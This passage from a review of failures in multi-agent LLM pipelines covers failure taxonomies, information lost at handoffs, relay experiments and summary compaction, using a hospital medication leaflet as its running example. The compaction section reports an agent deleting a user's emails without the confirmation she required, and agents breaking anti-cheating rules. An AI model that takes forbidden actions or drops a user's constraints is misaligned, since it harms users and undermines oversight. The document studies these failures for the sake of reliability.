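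| Verification | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% | The checker counts the words and skips the doses |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% | The orchestrator releases the leaflet before a clinician approves it |

The failures closest to losing a requirement in a handoff are losing earlier conversation and withholding information, which together make up less than 4% of the labels. That is weak evidence that handoffs are safe. An annotator who sees a 740-word leaflet that is over its limit will probably record a disobeyed requirement, whether the editor ignored the limit (a failure of compliance) or never received it (a failure of retention).

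Other researchers have sometimes overstated these findings. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite them as evidence that multi-agent systems "fail in production" at rates between 41% and 87%, but those rates come from benchmark runs. They also attribute 79% of the failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the model. That figure is close to the combined share of the first two groups, now 76.5%, and they treat every label in those groups as a fault of organisation. But if an editor agent is told to stay within 600 words and writes 740, the cause could just as well be a weak model.

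Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev without changing its model, GPT-4o. In some runs, a junior agent had ended a discussion before the agents had dealt with all the requirements, so the researchers rewrote the role instructions to let only the senior agent end it. Success on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A different repair changed the workflow so that the agents kept working until a reviewing agent was satisfied or the run reached a limit. This raised success to 40.6%, but most of the tasks still failed.

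### Agreeing too early

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The agents ran on open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, and the tasks were mostly question answering, with some coding. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the paper analyses the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round.

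The failures fell into six groups: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination and use of evidence. Language models did most of the sorting. To test the result, three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, at first without seeing the categories. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of the detailed labels.

The most useful part of the study is a comparison with 500 debates that ended correctly.

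| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Agents made reasoning mistakes equally often in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the team corrected them. Part of the gap in the last row follows from how the comparison is set up, since a debate that recovers from its error will usually end with the right answer. The figures for early agreement are more informative. When an agent in the minority began with the correct answer, the others overruled it more than twice as often as it persuaded them.

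Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Access to source documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. If the hospital's agents voted on "Zelmorin stops migraines", two that liked the livelier opening could outvote the one that had read the label. Giving all three the label would probably help more than adding four voters.

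Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. They treat coordination as a separate layer of a system, made up of the rules for who may message whom, who decides, how the team combines its answers and when it stops. A designer can then change those rules while keeping the model, tools and source material the same.

They tested five sets of rules with Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The agents could see past prices but could not search the web. The researchers measured the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and the score breaks down into three parts:

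Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 here. Calibration error is low if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is high if the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
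| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 |
| Separate forecasts, then an average | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 |

Discussion until agreement scored worst, at 0.249 + 0.026 − 0.094 = 0.181, with the poorest calibration and discrimination. But none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant in the paired tests, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the gap between this arrangement and the others would take about 500 questions. The sequence scored best but used 3.6 times as many tokens as the simple average. The study had no single agent for comparison, and the betting market's prices scored 0.152, slightly better than any of the teams.

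The ranking would not carry over directly to writing in any case. Averaging three forecasts makes sense, and averaging three leaflets does not.

### Will better models remove these failures?

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough, because a badly organised team of capable members can still fail, as human organisations do. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, offers some support. It found that stronger models brought inconsistent gains and that how a run unfolded mattered more. Some failures would also occur with any model, for example when a checker has to compare doses with a label it never receives.

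Other failures do come from weak models. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system in which an agent must list the members of a team in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model, formatting errors caused more than half of the failures on two of three benchmarks. A stronger model would probably avoid most of these errors. Kim and colleagues also found that more capable models did better in all their arrangements.

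Better models also help single agents, and may help them more than they help teams. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* found that the advantage of teams shrank when the researchers replaced ChatGPT with the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. A hospital that upgrades its model may therefore have less need for its multi-agent pipeline, even if the pipeline makes fewer mistakes.

The failure counts are also getting old. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues' public dataset still contained 1,642 runs in August 2026, from model families including GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and CodeLlama. The claim that organisation matters has held up reasonably well, but the percentages may be quite different for the strongest models of 2026.

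### What a count of failures leaves out

Most of the runs behind these counts were coding, reasoning or question-answering tasks, where a program can often check the answer. The counts are a poor guide to how often a team would get the tone of a leaflet wrong or let a claim grow stronger over several edits.

The possible failures also depend on the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context, as they might if the hospital's pipeline worked with an outside company's agent. Three of Cemri and colleagues' failure types do not arise there: repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversations that restart unexpectedly. These account for about a fifth of the labels in the original count. But new problems arise, such as an agent never discovering what another agent can do.

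An error labeled in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

A single mistake can also receive several labels. Suppose the planner leaves the ban on mentioning other migraine medicines out of its outline. The writer of the side-effects section then says that the nausea is milder than with older tablets, and the checker, working from the same outline, passes the text. An annotator could record withheld information, a disobeyed requirement and an incomplete check, though all three may stem from that one omission. To test whether the omission caused the error, someone would have to restore the line and rerun the pipeline several times, since the writer might have made the comparison anyway.

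## What is lost when one stage hands its work to the next?

Several recent experiments keep the model and the stages the same, change what one stage passes to the next, and measure how much the result suffers. They build on an idea older than language models, that an agent working only from the previous message cannot recover what that message left out.

### A ceiling and some arithmetic

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Let B be the brief, M₁ the planner's outline, and M₂ the notes that the next agent writes from the outline alone. Then

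I(B; M₂) ≤ I(B; M₁)

Here I(B; M) is the mutual information between the brief and a message, which measures how much the message reduces a reader's uncertainty about the brief. If the outline omits the helpline number, later agents can restore it only by guessing correctly, however much they edit the text.

The inequality limits how much information a handoff can preserve, but it doesn't determine how much a particular handoff loses. An agent that copies the outline word for word loses nothing. The inequality also holds only for a strict chain. An agent that opens the approved label or receives the brief again has a second source, so it can know more than the previous message contained.

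Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that under a standard way of scoring forecasts, the total loss in a chain of agents is the sum of the losses at each handoff, none of which can be negative. They also prove that a network of agents with a fixed body of evidence cannot beat one decision-maker who has all that evidence and uses it perfectly. Language models don't use evidence perfectly, so a clear summary may still help a model that a long brief would distract.

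Small losses at each handoff add up quickly. Suppose the hospital runs its agents one after another, with five handoffs between the planner and the editor, and each constraint has a 97% chance of surviving each handoff, independently of the others. A given constraint then reaches the editor with probability 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86, and all twelve reach it with probability 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 0.16. The editor would still receive about ten of the twelve on average, so most runs would look fairly good, but about five runs in six would be missing at least one constraint.

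Real constraints are unlikely to fail independently. The three bans in the leaflet's brief have no natural place in an outline, so a planner that drops one will probably drop the others. If all twelve constraints always survived or failed together, with the same 97% chance of surviving each handoff, the full set would reach the editor in 86% of runs instead of 16%.

Handoffs also differ in risk. Turning the brief into an outline is more likely to lose a constraint than adding a section to a text and passing the rest along unchanged. A constraint that survives the first rewriting may be fairly safe afterwards, because it is now in a form that later agents copy. The arithmetic is a good reason to measure the loss at each handoff, but it can't replace that measurement.

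### Early experiments and a sudden collapse

The first experiments with language models resembled the telephone game. In 2024, Perez and colleagues passed texts along chains of models and tracked how properties such as length and positivity changed. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues examined what happened to facts when models translated short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times.

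One news item, repeatedly translated through Thai, began with a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the fine had gone to a bus. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. Translation through French did much less damage. The facts also became less accurate when the models rephrased English documents instead of translating them.

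These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a writing pipeline would have no good reason to translate its text 100 times. Mohamed and colleagues concluded that distortion was unavoidable, but later work contradicts this. Their advice on reducing distortion has held up better. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change anything preserved more of the facts, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's output less random.

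In the March 2026 version of their paper, Ao and colleagues report a much faster collapse. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, and a single agent answered 90.7% correctly. In chains where only the first agent saw the question, accuracy was 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, compared with 25% for guessing. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 89.9% with one agent to 37.0% with three.

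The agents' instructions probably explain much of this. In the three-agent chain, the first agent had to write two or three paragraphs about what the question asked and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. The second reasoned from that analysis, and the third chose a letter. The analysis could leave out the four options, and without them the last agent had to choose a letter without knowing which answer it stood for. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) excluded the same benchmark from its analysis because its pipeline also discarded the options.

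Ao and colleagues also tried a chain in which the agents passed on four probabilities, one for each answer option. On a set of 50 questions, the three-agent chain scored 75.2% with probabilities and 58.1% with prose. The first agent had in effect answered the question before the first handoff, and the others only had to preserve four numbers. The comparison is therefore less a test of numbers against prose than of how much reasoning is done before information is lost.

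Another test measured how much a second source helps, using questions about 200 invented entities that no model could have learned about in training. A single agent scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. On the ordinary questions, searching Wikipedia did not help, presumably because the model already knew most of what it would have found.

### The price of a handoff

Bu and colleagues measured the loss more carefully in September 2026. They built short pipelines for maths problems, in which each stage was one model call, and ran them in two ways. In the strict arm, the first stage received the problem and every later stage received only the previous stage's output. In the full arm, the program re-grounded every later stage by putting the original problem above the previous stage's output. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length stayed the same.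 The decomposition tax is the difference:

tax = accuracy in the full arm − accuracy in the strict arm

The study covered 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Each test used 200 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of word problems, or MATH-500, a set of more advanced ones.

The largest loss was 40.5 percentage points, for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems with re-grounding and 15.0% in a strict four-stage pipeline. Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline, 17 showed a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did so on GSM-Hard. The three newest models in the study lost less on average than three comparable older ones, but Gemma 4 12B still lost 37.0 points, gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5 and Granite 4.1 8B lost 10.0.

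Re-grounding recovered some of the accuracy lost by splitting the work, but it did not make splitting worthwhile. Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call, far more than the pipeline solved with or without re-grounding. Across the tests in which a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, re-grounding closed a median of 63% of the gap.

Re-grounding gives each stage more text to work with, but the extra length alone evidently did not help. Bu and colleagues tested this on GSM-Hard with a placebo that showed each stage the problem with all but at most one of its words replaced by underscores. The placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, and accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models. The study does not rule out that a strict pipeline could have made up some of the loss if it had used the same number of tokens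 on, say, a second attempt.

### What the first message leaves out

The loss depended heavily on what the earlier stage was told to pass on. A condensing instruction was to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". A preserving instruction added "every relationship stated between them". Over the main tests, pipelines lost an average of 15.2 points with a condensing handoff and 3.9 with a preserving one.

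A made-up problem shows why the extra clause matters. Anna has 15 stamps, three fewer than twice as many as Ben, and the question is how many Ben has. The answer is 9. A condensed list might read "Anna: 15 stamps; difference: 3; factor: 2; find Ben's stamps". That list would also fit a problem in which Anna has three *more* than twice as many, where the answer is 6. The next agent cannot tell from the list which problem it is solving, however good it is at algebra.

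In the main tests, the condensing stages also wrote lists, while the preserving stages wrote prose. Bu and colleagues separated the effect of condensing from the effect of format in a three-stage pipeline. These are the losses for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and every relationship | 4.5 | 7.0 |
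| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

With a list, adding the clause about relationships cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The clause, which adds only a few words to one prompt, also reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard.

The results in the table depend on the mathematical wording of the prompts. When the researchers rewrote this pipeline's prompts without words such as "numerical quantities", the loss from a condensed list fell by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had shown a loss. The models may have followed "numerical quantities" too literally and dropped everything that was not a number. In a four-stage pipeline, however, four of five models still showed a loss after the rewording.

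### Where to show the brief again

Showing every stage the whole brief can use many tokens, so it helps to know which stage needs it most. An early stage seems the obvious choice, since everything later depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this in a pipeline where one agent restated the problem in full, a second condensed it, and a third had to solve it from the condensed version.

Re-grounding only the third agent worked better than re-grounding only the second for all seven models on both benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage raised the score by 25.0 points, re-grounding only the third agent raised it by 23.5, and re-grounding only the second lowered it by 2.5. The second agent could read the original problem but still had instructions to condense, so the third agent still received a list with the relationships missing. On MATH-500, re-grounding only the second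 agent was slightly worse than no re-grounding for all seven models. The reason it did harm is less clear, and on GSM-Hard it did so for only three of the seven.

In the Zelmorin pipeline, the handoff from the planner's outline to the section writers probably loses the most. If so, the section writers need their own copy of the brief, because they work after the loss, and giving the planner a second copy would help little. Gupta and colleagues fixed their security reports in a similar way, by having the agent that wrote the recommendations re-read the client's profile just before writing.

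Re-grounding repairs retention and guarantees nothing about compliance. The writing agents in Agents' Room could all read the length limit and still overran it.

### Predictions that failed

Bu and colleagues recorded predictions in dated files and scored them later, and many failed. The most ambitious was a rule for predicting which stage would do worse with a condensed message. They expected a loss where the receiving agent could only write down an arithmetic expression, and none where it could reason step by step. In a new pipeline with both kinds of agent, the one that could reason lost more on all four models. For Gemma 3 12B, re-grounding that agent gained 46.0 points, compared with 9.0 for the restricted one.

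Of the four predictions that could have separated that rule from a simpler rival, three failed and the fourth was void. So nobody can yet predict from a pipeline's prompts where the loss will occur. To find it, a designer has to re-ground one stage at a time and measure the difference.

Other failures concern how much a stage has to pass on. The researchers predicted almost no loss after a preserving handoff, but Qwen3-4B lost 34.0 points in one pipeline with such a handoff. They also expected that showing later stages half of the problem would recover at least 30% of the loss, but it recovered almost nothing on any of three models. Showing them three quarters of the problem recovered only 15% to 40%.

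The causes of the loss also changed in newer models. In the older models, an instruction to condense usually did more damage than restricting the next agent's reasoning. In Gemma 4 12B, the restriction mattered far more than the instruction.

The researchers originally planned to test a program that would choose which stages to re-ground, but they withdrew that plan's seven predictions after the experiments had ended. The broad finding is still solid because the loss is large and appears in models from many developers. The finer results, such as the exact contributions of lists and prose, deserve less confidence.

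### From maths problems to leaflets

The 40.5-point figure should not be applied to writing, because one missing relationship makes the whole answer to a maths problem wrong, while one missing constraint usually spoils only one line of a leaflet. This difference probably also explains why having half a problem helped so little. An editor that receives six of the twelve constraints can at least follow those six.

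Bu and colleagues could cleanly measure only one task outside mathematics, a word puzzle called LastLetter. Losses were smaller on the puzzle than on mathematics in all four comparisons, but these involved only two models. In the same pipeline, Qwen2.5-7B lost 27.0 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on the puzzle.

Lists do seem to tend to lose the same kind of information here, which is how items relate to each other. The leaflet's first constraint puts two doses in order: 5 mg once a day for seven days, then 10 mg once a day. A planner told to list the doses might write "Doses: 5 mg, 10 mg. Duration: seven days." A section writer could turn that into the correct schedule, or into one where patients start on 10 mg and drop to 5 mg after a week.

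Missing information is also easier to overlook in prose than in a benchmark, where a wrong number is marked wrong. A section writer that never received the ban on comparing medicines will still produce a fluent paragraph.

### Copying a brief

An agent that only has to pass a brief along has an easier job. In July 2026, Zeng's *Faithful, Not Corrective* tested this task with briefs for work such as moving a software system or responding to an incident. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, including people's roles, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. At each of six successive handoffs, an agent received only the previous message and had to rewrite the complete brief in an assigned format. After each handoff, a strong model answered twelve questions from the latest message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

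There were five formats:

- Free prose had no special requirements.
- Precise prose came with an instruction to convey every fact and to keep numbers, names and codes word for word.
- JSON, a common data format, had six fixed headings, including "quantities" and "prohibitions".
- Triples put each fact on a line as a subject, a relation and an object.
- Key-value lines gave each fact a label of the agent's choosing.

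With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six handoffs in every format. Precise prose kept every fact and used 143 tokens per message, compared with 194 for JSON. When each agent also had to explain first which item was most urgent, messages became 24% to 53% longer, but the share of surviving facts changed by less than two percentage points.

The few losses did not compound at a constant rate with each handoff. Key-value lines lost 2.7% of the facts when the first agent converted the brief, and almost none after that. A 2.7% loss at every handoff would have left only about 85% of the facts after six. Free prose was the only format that declined steadily, and it lost just 0.4 points between the first handoff and the sixth.

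A weak model did much worse. Zeng repeated the relay with a compressed version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary graphics card. After six handoffs, between 61.2% and 81.7% of the facts survived, depending on the format. A simpler measure, the share of facts still in the message word for word, shows how the formats differed.

| Format | After one handoff | After six handoffs |
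|---|---|---|
| Precise prose | 94.7% | 81.5% |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% |

JSON lost a lot in the first conversion but held up best after that. Zeng suggests that the fixed headings give every fact a place that survives rewriting, although the model's familiarity with JSON could also be the reason. For a leaflet, a "prohibitions" heading is attractive because it gives the bans a place that they lack in an outline. Precise prose was still slightly ahead after six handoffs, so there is little reason to switch to JSON in a short pipeline.

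The relay preserved mistakes about as reliably as correct facts. In another test with the weak model, a program replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. In chains where the original name had survived that far, the wrong name survived three more handoffs 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the format. The correct name survived about as often in chains without the replacement. The replacement did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

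Nothing else in those briefs contradicted the wrong name, so the agents could not correct it. Similarly, if the researcher's notes gave a dose incorrectly as 50 mg and the later agents never saw the label, they would copy the error faithfully and pass it to the editor. A reviewer with access to the source would have to catch it.

### Why the studies disagree

The agents' different jobs may explain why these studies' results differ. Every agent in the relay had to pass on everything. The worst maths pipelines began with an instruction to pass on only part of the problem, and Ao and colleagues had their first agent replace the question with an analysis. Zeng gives the same kind of explanation, arguing that a chain collapses only if its stages transform the content or a weak model copies it.

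This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it directly by giving one strong model both jobs. The models in the maths study had at most 24 billion parameters, so differences between models may explain some of the contrast with the relay. Even preserving instructions lowered those models' scores by a few points on average.

A writing pipeline has to rewrite the brief as an outline, but it can still pass the constraints on unchanged. The planner can decide what goes into each section, while an ordinary program copies the twelve constraints and sends them along with the outline.

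### Handing over what an agent has worked out

Some of what a later agent needs was never in the brief. For example, the clinician's corrections to successive drafts may follow a pattern that she has never put into words. An agent has to work out that pattern before it can pass it on.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (November 2026) studied this problem with 56 small text-based worlds. In one of them, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials, but the agent has to discover this by trial and error. Each attempt, or life, earns between zero and five marks. The rules of every world fit into 300 characters, and all six models averaged at least 4.6 marks when given the rules in that form.

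The study mainly compared one agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one life and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models did worse in the chain. For four of them, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did by its fourth life. The other two models did worse than that. The chain lost 19% to 48% of the single agent's gains from experience, depending on the model.

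Liu then changed one part of the handoff at a time. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the later lives, on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

| Arrangement | Marks out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Each note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Each note written from the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| No notes; each new agent receives the full record | 4.29 |
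| One agent plays every life | 4.24 |

Changing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the experience to 300 characters caused some, but most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous note. Writing each note from the full record instead, with the same length limit, recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model. These percentages come from the worlds with the largest losses. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 60%.

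Better instructions for the note writer hardly helped. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when it had to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. A longer note of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because it had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain.

Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. A fact that was correct in one note by GPT-6.1 Sol was also correct in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. On those rates alone, the share of correct facts would settle at roughly 56%, where gains balance losses. In the experiment, it levelled off at about 50%. The chain preserved conclusions well but was poor at reaching them. In worlds that the single agent had solved within two lives, the chain lost almost nothing.

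The clinician's corrections could be lost in the same way. Suppose she changes "reduces migraines" to "can reduce the number of migraine days" in one draft, and deletes "most patients feel better within weeks" in the next. An agent given only the last note and the latest draft would probably record a single wording change, while one given all her corrections could notice that she objects to any benefit stated more strongly than on the label. The hospital would therefore do well to store every marked-up draft and give the whole set to whichever agent writes the next note. The worlds in the experiment are artificial, so it is unknown how much this would help in editorial work, but it would mainly require some storage and a longer input for one agent.

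## How does a rule vanish or lose its force in a summary?

Liu's 300-character notes are an extreme case, but any agent that works for long enough depends on summaries of its own work. When its history approaches the limit of the context window, the software around the model requests a summary, discards most of the history, and lets the model continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The hospital's editor might undergo compaction after a dozen drafts and a long exchange with the clinician.

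Three things can happen to a rule in such a summary. Constraint 12 of the leaflet's brief, for example, requires a clinician's approval before release.

- The rule can disappear, as in "Leaflet edited and checked. Next step: release."
- It can remain but stop binding, as in "Leaflet ready for release. Clinician approval still outstanding." Nothing here tells the next agent to wait.
- The summary can contain a permission or requirement that nobody gave. "The clinician has approved the leaflet" is an invention if she never did, and so is "The clinician must approve every change of wording."

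### Rules that disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call side constraints, which are a user's requirements or preferences about how a system carries out a task. A side constraint applies to later steps until the user changes it or its scope ends. Removing it leaves the goal the same but changes which actions are acceptable. The clinician's approval fits this definition because the hospital could produce exactly the same leaflet without it.

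Their first experiment followed an incident from February 2026, when Meta's AI alignment director reported that her email agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm first. The researchers' agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, and had a mailbox of 460 emails and a tool for deleting them. The user asked for suggestions on what to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The program compacted the history once, when it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "Keep going", and nobody approved a deletion at any point.

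The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each one with five different messages, which made 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions after compaction and in none before it, although the zero rests on only 20 runs. Only 5 of the 20 summaries still contained the constraint. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that started from a summary without the constraint, and in 2 of the 25 that started from a summary with it.

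The program restored the constraint to the agent's context by repeating it in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In some of these, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

The summary instructions included a heading for constraints and preferences. A "prohibitions" heading worked well in Zeng's relay, where each agent had to pass on a short brief and nothing else. Such a heading evidently helps much less when the rule is one sentence in a history of 100,000 tokens.

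Wang and colleagues tested 15 constraints in long histories of three kinds: chat, tool use and online research. The constraint was usually in the first user message, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained it. Retention averaged 17% across all methods, or about 23% without the two that merely cut text and kept almost no constraints.

Even a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98% of the constraints in research histories but 6.7% in chats when given the same summarising instructions. Each chat history combined more than 100 separate conversations, so the chat figure is probably lower than it would be for one long, coherent exchange.

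### Length, position and emphasis

Retention fell as histories grew. It reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, far above the rates at 100,000. The summaries, however, hardly grew. In one configuration, gpt-oss-120b used an average of 533 tokens to summarize the shorter histories and 631 for the longer ones, which contained ten times as much material.

A constraint also did better near the end of the history. These are the retention rates for that configuration.

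| Position of the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle user message | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern is explained by each message's distance from the summarising instruction, which comes directly after the history. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to the instruction but doesn't change the last message's distance from it. A writing brief is normally in the worst position because it comes first.

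Users can make a constraint somewhat more likely to survive a summary by repeating or emphasizing it. Retention rose quickly over the first ten or so repetitions and levelled off at around 30. Putting "This is an important constraint:" before the constraint raised retention from 24.4% to 38.3% in the same configuration. Saying instead that it applied for the rest of the session raised retention to 36.3%, and using both phrases raised it to 37.1%.

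To see how the losses affected behaviour, the researchers took six constraints and let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to a request that tested each one. The model complied in 31.8% of cases when it had only the summary, barely more than the 27.8% when it had never been given the constraint. It complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history and 99.7% when the program added the constraint after the summary. A short context with the rule at the end therefore worked better than a complete record with the rule buried in it. However, a single response to one request is an easier test than the inbox, where the agent had many chances to break a constraint.

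### What real users lose

Laboratory constraints such as "write every number as a word" are mostly unrelated to the histories around them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, instead studied real user requests to coding agents. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 recorded sessions, then called the model again to judge whether the next summary preserved each one.

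About 81% of the rules survived in the summary. Specifications of what to build, the largest group, disappeared 6.2% of the time. Process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, disappeared 35.9% of the time, and scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone, disappeared 36.8% of the time. With a stricter judge model from another family, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, but the broad pattern was the same. The sample is small, with only 39 process instructions.

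The 81% and the 17% measure different things, because the coding figure includes many requirements that describe the product itself, which side constraints by definition do not. Even so, process instructions and exclusions survived in nearly two thirds of the coding cases, so rules do seem to survive more often in real sessions than in the artificial histories. The models also differed, and users did not always state their rules at the very beginning.

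Five of the leaflet's twelve constraints, its three bans and its two process rules, belong to the two vulnerable groups.

Repeated compaction makes the loss of rules worse. Later summaries build on earlier ones, and nothing restores a missing rule. Salle and colleagues also ran agents on a benchmark that required them to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth lacked 1.93 and the thirtieth lacked 2.65.

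On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left 2.73 of the three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. Claude never left out all three at once. The models all date from early 2026 or before.

### Why goals outlast limits

The instructions for those summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but Salle and colleagues suspect that the models selected the information needed to continue the task. An agent has to know what it is building and which parts are finished, whereas missing prohibitions do not stop it from working, even though the work will be wrong.

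Agents can also find evidence of their goals outside the summary, in the work itself. A coding agent can reopen its files and see which features exist. An editor can open the leaflet and find the headings, the dose and the name "Zelmorin", but the draft doesn't show what is banned or that approval is needed.

The loss of a rule is easy to overlook because benchmark scores may not fall. Compacting more often did not measurably lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, because the scores mostly depended on what the agents built. Similarly, if a hospital graded its leaflets on clarity, their marks could stay steady even if the approval rule disappeared from every summary.

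Whether agents are more likely to break a rule after a summary drops it depends on the task. In the program-building runs, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. In the users' sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the agent had already broken a rule before any compaction.

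The inbox experiment showed a much clearer connection than the coding sessions did, presumably because tidying an inbox leads directly to the forbidden action. Half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never came up again. The clinician's approval comes up in every run, at the moment of release, so the inbox experiment is the closer comparison.

### What compaction theory proves

Even an ideal summariser would face one difficulty, because it has to write the summary before the question is asked. The editor's model compacts its history in the middle of drafting, and another call later has to determine whether the leaflet may go out. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) formulates this as a mathematical problem and shows that it matches an older one.

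In the older problem, Alice knows a set of facts and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question that Alice has not seen and must answer it using only her message. The length of the shortest message that keeps his errors below a chosen level is the problem's one-way communication complexity.

Compaction has the same structure. If H is the history, q the later question, C the procedure that writes the summary and A the procedure that reads it, then

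answer = A(C(H), q)

C does Alice's job and A does Bob's, so any pair of procedures for one problem can be used for the other, with the same errors on every history and question. The shortest adequate summary is therefore exactly as long as the shortest adequate message, and known results about messages also apply to summaries.

Some records can't be shortened much without causing errors later. Suppose an agent has recorded the N outside software packages that a project uses, and someone may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with security flaws. If two different sets of packages had the same summary, a reader relying on it would give the wrong answer for one of the sets when asked about a package that only the other contains. Every possible set therefore needs its own summary. With 2ᵐ possible package names, the summary needs at least N × (m − log₂ N) bits, which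 is about as long as the uncompressed list when N is small compared with the number of possible names.

The theorem also shows where loss is avoidable. If the reader has a list of twelve possible rules and needs to know which are in force, twelve bits can distinguish all 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Even written out in full, the leaflet's constraints would take only a couple of hundred tokens. The summaries in Wang and colleagues' tests averaged roughly 300 to 860 tokens, so they had room for the single rule that each was supposed to keep, but the models used the space for other content.

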